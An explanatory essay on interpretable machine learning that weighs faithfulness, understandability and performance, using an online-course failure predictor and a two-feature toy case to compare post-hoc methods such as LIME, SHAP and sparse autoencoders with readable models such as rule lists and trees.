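# Faithfulness, understandability and performance as competing requirements for interpretable neural networks

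## What faithfulness, understandability and performance mean, and how each is measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model makes its predictions and how to present the reasons in a form people can use. It matters most for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple mathematical operations, and training adjusts the numbers in those operations, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) attributes both the success of these networks and their opacity to the stacking of layers. Composing many non-linear functions lets a network learn patterns at several levels of abstraction, but turning that composition into reasons a person can follow remains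 an open problem.

People who want an interpretable network usually want its explanations to describe what the network actually did (faithfulness) and to be something their intended readers can understand and reason with (understandability). They also want the network to still predict well on cases outside its training data (performance). Much of the research on interpretable networks is about why it is hard to meet all three requirements at once.

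### The running example and some basic terms

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the Swiss university EPFL, uses a master's-level online course in digital signal processing as one of its test cases. The course consisted of ten weeks of video lectures and quizzes, and 23.1% of its 4,012 students passed. The teachers would like to know early which students are likely to fail, so that they can send a reminder or offer tutoring in time. Each student's clicks are turned into 45 input variables, called features, such as the total number of video clicks in a week or the delay before the student opens a lecture. The network receives these features for the first four weeks (40% of the course) and predicts whether the student will pass or fail.

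Suppose the network gives one student a 0.90 probability of failing. A teacher who wants to write to that student needs to know why, but can't learn that from reading the network's parameters. A model is called a black box when nobody can follow how it gets from input to prediction, even if they can see every parameter.

An explanation can cover a single prediction or the whole model. For the one student, a local explanation might be that irregular study and weak quiz results pushed the prediction towards failure. A global explanation might be a short decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions about the features, that approximates the network's predictions for all students. Camburu is sceptical that a global explanation can also supply the local ones. Anyone who has the tree can run the single student through it, but a simple model can hardly capture every irregularity that a highly non-linear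 network has learned, so the tree may be right about most students and wrong about this one. Most of the work discussed below concerns explanations of single predictions.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the network after training, which leaves the network and its predictions unchanged. One common procedure fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network either everywhere or near one input, and takes the explanation from the surrogate. An intrinsically interpretable model is explained by its own structure. In a decision tree, for example, the questions that lead to an answer are the reasons for it. Engineers can also build neural networks this way, for instance with one part that selects a few features and another that predicts from only those features. As Camburu points out, the two parts are normally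 trained together. The requirement to explain can therefore change the predictions, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better.

### The three-way trade-off, and what became of it

In the abstract of the May 2024 preprint, Swamy and colleagues describe interpretability for neural networks as "a trade-off between three key requirements": faithfulness, understandability and performance. They argue that most existing methods compromise at least one of these. Post-hoc methods have limited faithfulness because the reader has to trust an approximation of the network. Automatic feature masks, in which an algorithm chooses which features to pass to the predictor and which to blank out, are hard to understand. Intrinsically interpretable models such as decision trees predict less well. They consider these shortcomings unacceptable in education and healthcare, and propose InterpretCC, a family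 of networks that selects a few features or groups of features for each input and predicts from those alone.

These criticisms are not equally well supported. Swamy and colleagues can cite earlier work that found post-hoc explanations biased and inconsistent. They offer no test of their own against decision trees, since their main comparison covers only InterpretCC, an ordinary network and other interpretable neural networks. Their criticism of automatic masks is a bit odd, because the simpler of the two InterpretCC designs also learns its mask automatically, without anyone specifying which features belong together. Presumably they object to masks that have too many entries, or entries that mean little to the reader, rather than to automation itself.

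The preprint's impact statement says that interpretability and performance "do not necessarily need to be a trade-off", and that the experiments demonstrate this. This is compatible with the abstract if the trade-off described there is a pattern in existing methods, not a limit on what any method could achieve. But someone who read only the abstract would probably think it was such a limit.

The paper then appeared at ICLR 2025 under a new title, *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, and its abstract no longer included the sentence about the three requirements. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) instead write there that interpretable networks aim for accurate predictions and faithful explanations, but that the explanations are often too complex for anyone to act on. The paper's closing sentence still presents InterpretCC as "a tradeoff between human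 specification, explanation certainty, and performance".

Explanation certainty is close to faithfulness, and performance keeps its meaning, but human specification differs from understandability because it is the work of deciding, before training, which features belong together under a heading that a teacher would recognise, such as "regularity" or "effort". On this view, making explanations understandable takes labour and may reduce accuracy, since a grouping that carries little signal can make the predictions worse. Swamy and colleagues do not think an accurate prediction is worth having in an applied setting if it means losing a useful explanation.

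Neither version of the trade-off follows from a theorem. Whether the requirements conflict is mostly a question about particular methods on particular data, and the answer depends heavily on how each requirement is measured.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's own computation, regardless of whether the model's reasons are sensible. If a network predicts that a student will fail signal processing from the hour at which the student logs in, the faithful explanation is the login hour, and a more sensible reason would be less faithful. Swamy and colleagues test on artificial data whose true pattern they know, so they can separate how well an explanation recovers the features that generated the labels from how well it matches the model's computation. They do not measure the second, but score explanations that are part of the model at 100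 by construction and give only an upper bound of 100 for post-hoc explanations.

An explanation can give the same outputs as the model without matching its computation. For example, a surrogate tree could agree with the course network on all 4,012 students but use the number of quizzes attempted where the network uses regularity of study. The outputs would match because students in this course who study regularly also attempt their quizzes, but the tree's explanation of them would be wrong. The tree and the network would then disagree about a student who studies every evening and skips every quiz.

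In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement of outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, a stricter standard that requires agreement of process. Under this standard, an explanation must be an algorithm with intermediate steps, and it is faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match those the network computes there, over a specified range of inputs. Most explanations that a teacher would read, such as "low regularity, few video clicks", cannot be assessed this way because they have no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

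An explanation can also match a network's internal values closely and still lead to different predictions. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that describe an image classifier's internal state as a mixture of a few concepts, which are human-meaningful properties such as "fur" or "head". Earlier methods chose the concepts so that the mixture reproduced the classifier's internal values as closely as possible. But if the classifier's last stage is sensitive enough to those values, a tiny error in them causes a large change in the prediction. Bhusal and colleagues took images that the classifier had all classified correctly and replaced its internal values with the concept mixture. With an earlier method called CRAFT, accuracy on the class "train" fell to 40%. Their own method, which adds a penalty for changing the predictions, kept it at 100%. That method should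 do well on this test, because it is partly optimised for output agreement. Still, CRAFT's result shows why internal resemblance alone is not enough to judge faithfulness.

For explanations that simply cite features, researchers mostly fall back on removal tests. Write $p(x)$ for the probability the model gives to its prediction for input $x$, and $S$ for the set of features that the explanation cites. Two common scores are

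$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } S)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } S)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls without the cited features, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much it falls with only the cited features, and despite its name it should be small. Suppose the explanation for our student cites regularity and quiz results. Without those two features, the predicted probability of failure drops from 0.90 to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those two, it drops to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good, because the cited features account for most of the prediction and the other 43 add little.

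Both scores test only the model's behaviour, though they are more stringent tests than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. They can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

- An explanation that cites all 45 features has a perfect sufficiency of 0, since keeping everything changes nothing. The score means something only together with a limit on length.
- Suppose the network predicts failure whenever a student abandons the quizzes or abandons the videos, and this student has abandoned both. An explanation that cites only the quizzes names a perfectly good reason. Its comprehensiveness is 0 all the same, because the videos alone keep the prediction in place. This is no freak case: Camburu shows that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of features.
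- A network that expects 45 inputs needs 45 inputs, so "removing" a feature really means putting in some neutral value. Camburu warns that this may create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that importance scores from such inputs may be unreliable. If someone sets video clicks to zero and leaves the pause count at forty, the result is a student who paused forty times in videos that he never opened. Nobody knows what the network ought to predict for him.

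Bhusal and colleagues delete concepts from the classifier's inner state one after another, most important first, and track how fast accuracy falls. Then they start from a blank state, put the concepts back, and track how fast accuracy recovers. These measures resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but use accuracy over a set of images instead of the probability of one prediction. Averaging over images reduces the influence of unusual cases, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

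### Measuring understandability

The easiest way to measure understandability is to count the features or concepts used in one prediction or explanation. Using few of them is called sparsity, and it is the usual proxy, on the assumption that people can handle three reasons better than thirty. Swamy and colleagues report the share of features that InterpretCC uses for each input. On the course data, it uses about 10% of the 45 features, or four or five per student. On film review snippets averaging seven words, it uses 59.8% of the words, or about four per snippet. The percentages are very different, but the amount to read is about the same, so the raw count is probably more useful.

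Counting entries also doesn't show when only a few of them matter. Bhusal and colleagues measure this with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Four concepts with equal weights of 0.25 give an index of 0, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.6. A higher index means that a few concepts dominate, which should make the explanation easier to understand.

How sparse a method is can depend on its settings. Swamy and colleagues list the popular post-hoc methods LIME and SHAP as "not sparse" in a table of their 2024 preprint. The corresponding table in the 2025 version lists them as "sparse", although neither method had changed. The text adds that users can configure both methods to be sparse, but that they tend to pick a broad range of features with default settings.

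A more serious problem is that a short explanation can be incomprehensible. One of the 45 course features, "RegPeriodicityDayHour", concerns how regularly a student works at the same hours of the day. An explanation with only this feature has the best possible sparsity score, but most teachers could do nothing with it. In Bhusal and colleagues' image tests, CRAFT explains the label "rabbit" mainly by the head, while their own method highlights the fur on the body. They grant that people may find the head more intuitive, but argue that it is a mistake to assume the network relies on the same features as people. If they are right about this classifier, the explanation that people find more natural is less faithful.

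Measuring understandability eventually requires asking people. Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers predictions for four students of the signal-processing course, each with explanations from several interpretable networks. The teachers scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they helped them understand the prediction, judge whether the model deserved trust, and give the student feedback, as well as whether they had enough detail and whether every detail was necessary. The feedback item measures actionability, which is whether an explanation helps its reader decide what to do next, and a feature count cannot capture this.

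All of these are ratings of what teachers think of an explanation, and a teacher can find an explanation clear but still misunderstand the model. An experimenter could test understanding more directly by giving people the explanation and asking them to use it, for example to predict the model's output for a new student or to spot a case in which the model is wrong. Such tasks are slower and more expensive to run than questionnaires, which are in turn more expensive than counting features, so the measures that are easiest to apply are also the least direct measures of understanding.

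### Measuring performance

Performance seems the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy, which is the share of its predictions on the held-back data that are correct. Swamy and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset, use 10% for adjustments, and test on the other 10%.

For a course that most people fail, accuracy is a poor guide. If 75 of 100 students fail, a "model" that predicts failure for everybody is right 75% of the time and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy deals with this by computing the accuracy for each outcome separately and averaging:

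$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correctly predicted fails}}{\text{all fails}} + \frac{\text{correctly predicted passes}}{\text{all passes}}\right)$$

A model that predicts failure for every student identifies all of the fails and none of the passes, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. In the signal-processing course, where 23.1% of students passed, the same model would have a plain accuracy of 76.9%. This is why Swamy and colleagues report balanced accuracy for their course data and plain accuracy for their other, more even datasets. Their ordinary, uninterpretable network for the course has a balanced accuracy of 82.81%, averaged over three training runs, which should be compared with 50% rather than 76.9%.

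Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so in this course each passing student counts about 3.3 times as much as each failing one. If the teachers think missing a student in trouble is worse than bothering one who would have passed anyway, neither measure quite reflects their priorities. When someone reports that interpretability lowered performance by two points, it is worth checking which measure they used.

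### A toy case in which the three conflict

Suppose there are only two features, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0). All four combinations are equally likely, and the label is 1 when exactly one feature is present.

| A | B | Label | Neural network | A weighted sum with a threshold | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
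| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0.5 |

In a very small network, one inner unit computes $h = A + B$, another computes $k = \max(0, A + B - 1)$, and the output is $h - 2k$. The network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, which gives it an accuracy of 100%.

One model that people can read at a glance gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features that are present, and predicts 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$. To get the first row right, $t$ must be at least 0. The middle rows require the weights of A and B to each exceed $t$, so their sum must exceed $2t$, which is at least $t$ because $t$ is not negative. But the last row requires that the same sum not exceed $t$. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions, so the model, though perfectly transparent, must get at least one row wrong and can reach at most 75% accuracy.

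One could instead keep the accurate network and explain it afterwards with a linear surrogate, a weighted sum that comes as close as possible to the network's outputs by least squares. Among the cases where the network outputs 1, A is present half of the time. Among the cases where it outputs 0, A is also present half of the time. Knowing A on its own therefore tells the surrogate nothing, and the same goes for B, so the best fit gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 throughout. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters to this network. In fact, changing either one always reverses the prediction. (LIME, which fits its surrogates near one input and balances their fidelity against their complexity, would come up with weights other than zero, but their signs would differ from input to input.)

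The removal tests also perform poorly on this example. In the last row, both features are present and the network predicts 0, and the correct explanation includes both A and B. If removing a feature means setting it to absent, removing both turns the input into the first row, for which the network also predicts 0. The prediction does not change, so the correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0. An explanation that includes only A gets the maximum comprehensiveness of 1, because removing A flips the prediction, but it also gets the worst possible sufficiency.

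A full table of the model's output for every possible input is exact, and anyone can read one with four rows. With ten yes/no features, the table would have 1,024 rows. With 45 course features, it would have about 35 trillion, even if every feature were yes/no. A table that large still satisfies faithfulness and performance, but nobody can understand it.

The conflict depends on the form of explanation required. The rule "The label is 1 when exactly one feature is present" is short and exact, and it would be no longer with ten features. A decision tree that tests A and then B also gets all four rows right, so the example isn't evidence against trees in general. Even the weighted sum can reproduce the label exactly if it may include a term for A and B occurring together, with weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the pair. But somebody has to know which pair to include, and the 45 features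 of the signal-processing course make 990 pairs.

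## The case for keeping the most accurate network and explaining it afterwards

One response to the trade-off is to train the network for performance alone and explain it afterwards, so that no single model has to meet all three requirements. The signal-processing network would then keep its balanced accuracy of 82.81%. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) says an advantage of post-hoc interpretation is that people can interpret an opaque model "without sacrificing predictive performance". Only faithfulness and understandability still conflict, and both are now properties of the explanation.

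### Reasons to separate the explanation from the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the practical case for explaining a model afterwards in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A model-agnostic procedure only needs to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs, so it works on any model. If the university replaces its course network with a better one, its teachers still get the same kind of explanation. If it had committed to decision trees, it would have to keep using them or retrain its teachers.

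Different readers can also get different explanations of the same network. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. A post-hoc explanation can also use different inputs from the model's. Many text classifiers turn each word into a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but the explanation can still refer to the words. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation, and that there is little reason to use one where a simple model predicts equally well.

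Another argument is that people explain many of their own decisions afterwards. Lipton points out that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) apply this to medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, noting that clinicians rely on experts whose explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their judgements. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software highlighted the image regions behind its predictions than when it gave only the predictions, and they were more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong.

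An explanation can be useful without being faithful. But the comparison with people doesn't show that post-hoc explanations are faithful, and Lipton also uses it to warn that admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. One can at least ask a doctor follow-up questions and hold her to her reasons in the next case, which is hard to do with a highlighted X-ray. Hatherley et al. (2025) themselves conclude in *Data over dialogue* that current post-hoc methods can't overcome the opacity of medical AI.

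*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations with simplified scientific models. Scientists learn from models they know are false in detail, and an approximate explanation of a network can likewise suggest a hypothesis about the world, which they then test. This seems right for research, where a bad explanation wastes an experiment. The argument applies less well to the teacher, who writes to a student without running an experiment first.

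### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple surrogate around one input. For the student with a 0.90 probability of failing, it would work roughly like this:

1. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the student's data, each of which keeps some of the 45 features and replaces the others.
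2. It runs the network on every copy and records the predicted probability of failure.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real student, so that a copy with two changes counts more than one with thirty.
4. It fits a weighted sum to these results, using at most $K$ features. The features with non-zero weights, and the weights themselves, are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

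$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered copy of the real input $x$, and $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the network near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises the surrogate's complexity, for example by ruling out any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call the balance between these two terms the "fidelity-interpretability trade-off". Performance is not part of it because $f$ is fixed. Raising $K$ allows a closer imitation and makes the explanation longer, but it doesn't change the network's predictions.

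In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) measure a surrogate's fidelity against the network's outputs instead of the true answers, so a good surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by running it on decision trees and sparse linear models that used at most ten features per prediction. They could read the features that mattered directly from these models, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is encouraging, but no one can check LIME this way on a network that needs it, and such a network may behave less simply near a given input.

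They also showed that explanations can reveal when a performance score is misleading. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-back posts. LIME's explanations included words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. A second version, trained with many such words removed, reached only 88.6%. On new websites about the same subjects, the first version got 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Online workers without machine-learning training were good at picking the better version from the explanations, whereas anyone choosing by held-back accuracy would have picked the worse one.

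Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

LIME's explanation depends on how much weight it gives to inputs that differ from the one being explained. In the toy case with features A and B, the network correctly outputs 1 when only A is present. If that input has a weight of 1 and each changed feature halves the weight, the best-fitting surrogate has a coefficient of 1/3 for A being present and 1/3 for B being absent. More generally, if each change multiplies the weight by $w$, both coefficients are $(1-w)/(1+w)$. For the same network, they are therefore about 0.05 with a wide neighbourhood ($w = 0.9$) and about 0.82 with a narrow one ($w = 0.1$).

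A reader also can't tell which other inputs a LIME explanation applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore proposed anchors in *Nothing Else Matters*. An anchor is an if-then rule: when its conditions hold, the prediction stays the same with high probability, whatever values the other features take. In the toy case, the anchor would be "A is present and B is absent", because neither condition alone determines the output.

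### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduce SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses them to divide a model's prediction among the input's features. SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is the expected output when nothing is known about the input. It then reveals the features' values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Because this change can depend on the order, SHAP averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

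Write $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $n$ for the number of features. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change from learning feature $i$ when $S$ is already known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

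The toy case's two features can be revealed in only two orders. When A is present and B is absent, the network outputs 1, and its average output over all four inputs is 0.5. Learning first that A is present changes nothing, because the output is still equally likely to be 1 or 0. Learning next that B is absent raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. In this order A gets 0 and B gets 0.5. The other order gives B 0 and A 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 over the two orders. Adding both features' values to the average output of 0.5 gives the network's output of 1.

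The linear surrogate's two zeros describe each feature's average effect over all inputs, whereas the two values of 0.25 account for the gap between this output and the average one. Both are calculated correctly. The whole gap comes from the combination of A and B, and as *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains, Shapley values share such interaction effects among the features involved. Some other importance scores don't share them. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, gives all the importance to one of the two features on the same problem.

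A reader can't work out the network's rule from SHAP values of 0.25 for each feature. Consider a second model that outputs $0.5 + 0.5A - 0.5B$. At this input it also outputs 1, and SHAP again gives each feature 0.25. But setting A to 0 lowers the second model's output to 0.5 and the network's to 0. Because the explanations are identical, a reader relying on them would predict the same response from both models and be wrong about at least one.

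Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only credits of this additive kind with three properties. The credits must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must get no credit (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three properties. With the weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 above, its surrogate predicts 7/9 for the input it is meant to explain, while the network outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee show that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if it uses a different closeness weighting and no complexity penalty. They call this version Kernel SHAP.

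The proof assumes that someone has already decided what the model's output is when a feature is unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves this choice open and that it affects the result. If "unknown" means "absent" in the toy case, instead of an average over present and absent, A gets a credit of 1 and B gets 0. So the same network at the same input has several defensible explanations:

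| Explanation | Credit for A being present | Credit for B being absent | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate for all inputs | 0 | 0 | The average effect of each feature |
| LIME with the weights above | 1/3 | 1/3 | The best straight-line fit near this input |
| SHAP, averaging over unknown features | 0.25 | 0.25 | The difference from the average output |
| SHAP, setting unknown features to absent | 1 | 0 | The difference from an input with neither feature |

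The last column is at least as important as the numbers, but it is easy to leave out when showing the result to a teacher.

With 45 features, the exact formula needs $v(S)$ for about 35 trillion sets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes methods that avoid this computation, including Kernel SHAP, random sampling of feature combinations, and faster methods for particular kinds of model. Many of them treat the features as independent and fill in unknown features with values from other students, so they can create students who could not exist, as the removal tests do.

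### Gradients and concepts

Researchers who can look inside the network can calculate its gradient instead of using thousands of altered copies of an input. The gradient is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, and a picture of these numbers is called a saliency map. Lipton warns that the map is only local, so it may look very different after a change to a single pixel. In the toy network with both features present, the gradient is −1 for each, so a slight decrease in either would raise the output. Where only A is present, the output is at a peak and has no single slope.

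Using gradients can also avoid the need to redesign a network. *Hide-and-Seek* (Tagaris and Stafylopatis, 2020) compares two ways of mapping the image regions behind a prediction. Class activation mapping requires the network to end in a particular arrangement of layers, which reduces performance somewhat. Its successor, Grad-CAM, uses gradients to determine the importance of each internal pattern. It works with a much broader range of networks and does not affect their performance.

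Pixels are often too small a unit for a useful explanation. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) instead uses a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped". The user collects images that show the concept and random images for comparison, and runs the trained network on both sets. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal values for the two sets, which gives a direction that represents "striped". TCAV calculates the share of zebra images for which a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

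The result is in the user's own terms, and the network needs no retraining. However, Bhusal and colleagues note that somebody has to collect the examples by hand, which limits the method to concepts that people thought of in advance. A teacher who tested for "regularity" and "effort" would never learn that the network relied on the login hour.

### Sparse autoencoders in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, or token. Redesigning such a model around each explanation people want is impractical, so most attempts to interpret it start from the trained network. Its internal values, or activations, are hard to read because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis, superposition, in which the model represents more properties than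 a layer has units and so stores them as overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull these directions apart. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer and computes a much longer list

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

where training sets $M$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of $c$. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few non-zero entries. Researchers usually call the entries features, or latents when they want to avoid confusion with input variables. Ideally each latent stands for one thing, so that a reader could replace thousands of activations with a note like "legal language, a date, a negation".

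The approach has spread to fairly large models. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides such autoencoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Researchers judge an autoencoder by several measures, which correspond quite well to the three requirements:

| Measure | What researchers do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Compare the rebuilt activations with the originals | Faithfulness to the internal values |
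| Active latents | Count the non-zero entries for one token | Understandability |
| Label score | Check whether a short label for a latent predicts where it is active | Understandability |
| Loss after substitution | Put the rebuilt activations into the model and measure its predictions | Faithfulness in behaviour, and the performance of the rewritten model |

The last measure has two uses. The autoencoder does not affect the original model's performance, so a worse result after substitution means that the explanation is incomplete. But if someone wanted to run the rewritten version, to be sure that the explanation was complete, the same measure would show how much performance they would lose.

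*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) measures reconstruction error as the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstruction does not explain. The experiments reconstruct the activations of one layer of Gemma-2 2B using 65,536 latents, of which 32 to 128 are active at a time. Even 128 is only 0.2% of the latents, but it is still a lot to read for one token.

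*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the other measures for the same language model. It measures substitution by "loss recovered", which is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it predicts as badly as with the layer blanked out. It measures labels with an automated score, in which a language model replaces the human reader. One autoencoder trained on a small random sample of the data has about 1,700 active latents, a loss recovered of 0.995 and a label score of 0.648. A sparser one trained on the same amount of data has about 1,176 active latents and scores 0.993 and 0.659. So cutting the active latents by almost a third slightly improves the labels but makes the model's predictions slightly worse. An autoencoder trained on a hundred times as much data has about 1,924 active latents and scores 0.997 and 0.689.

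A loss recovered of 0.995 can still mean a significant drop in performance, because the score is measured against a very weak baseline, the model with a layer blanked out. If the model's loss were 2 normally and 12 with the layer blanked out, a score of 0.995 would mean a loss of 2.05. That increase may matter for a model whose developers work hard for small improvements.

In practice, a reader would look at only the ten or twenty most active of the 1,924 latents for each token, and the score of 0.997 doesn't apply to that shorter list. Choosing $K$ in LIME involves the same tension, except that here the faithfulness score is for a longer explanation than the one the reader sees.

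Autoencoders can be made more faithful without adding latents by restricting them to a single domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on text from one domain with Google's earlier general-purpose ones for Gemma 2. The specialised autoencoders explain about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and the model predicts better when their reconstructions replace its activations. A hospital that only uses a model on medical text might accept this restriction, as long as nobody relies on the explanations for anything else.

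## The case for models simple enough to read

Post-hoc methods keep the accurate network but explain it only approximately. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is a poor trade-off when a prediction can affect someone's parole, credit or medical treatment, and that developers should instead build a model people can read.

She first argues that if an explanation always matched the black box, people could use it to make predictions and discard the black box. If it doesn't always match, it is sometimes wrong, and its reader can't tell when. For example, a surrogate that agrees with the course network on 90% of students misdescribes the network for the other 10%, and the teacher doesn't know which students those are.

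One in ten may be too optimistic, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a score that ignores it.

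The dilemma applies only to explanations meant to replace the whole model. The anchor "A is present and B is absent" is exactly right about the toy network, but it covers only one of the four inputs, so it can't replace the network. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin has a separate objection to incomplete explanations. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Both may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but neither helps anyone understand why it classified the photograph as a husky.

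Rudin says accuracy often doesn't require opacity, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. She worked on predicting electrical failures under New York's streets from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes made a much bigger difference. This is one project described by a participant, but it suggests that a benchmark on a fixed dataset doesn't measure part of the value of a readable model.

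### Trees, rule lists and point scores

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) distinguish readable models that a person can work through from start to finish, such as small decision trees, from those a person can understand one part at a time, such as additive models.

A rule list is about as simple as the first kind gets. Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data:

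1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The explanation of a prediction is the rule that applied and the earlier rules that didn't. It is exact because the computer only checks those rules. According to Rudin, the rule list has similar error rates on these data to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

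CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, another rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The same objective works for decision trees, with leaves (the end points of the tree) in place of rules. The number of possible models is enormous, so algorithms of this kind rely on theorems that let them discard most candidates unexamined.

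Older methods, of which CART (1984) is the best known, avoid the search by choosing one question at a time. The toy case shows how this can fail. Neither feature is informative on its own, so asking about either one brings no immediate improvement. A procedure that looks only one question ahead may therefore stop with no questions at all and be right half the time. A search over whole trees finds the one with four leaves and no errors, which scores better than a single leaf whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/6.

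Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this difference to argue against the statistician Leo Breiman, one of the founders of the field and a co-inventor of CART. In 2001, Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART's trees, and that there may have been better trees that computers of the time couldn't find.

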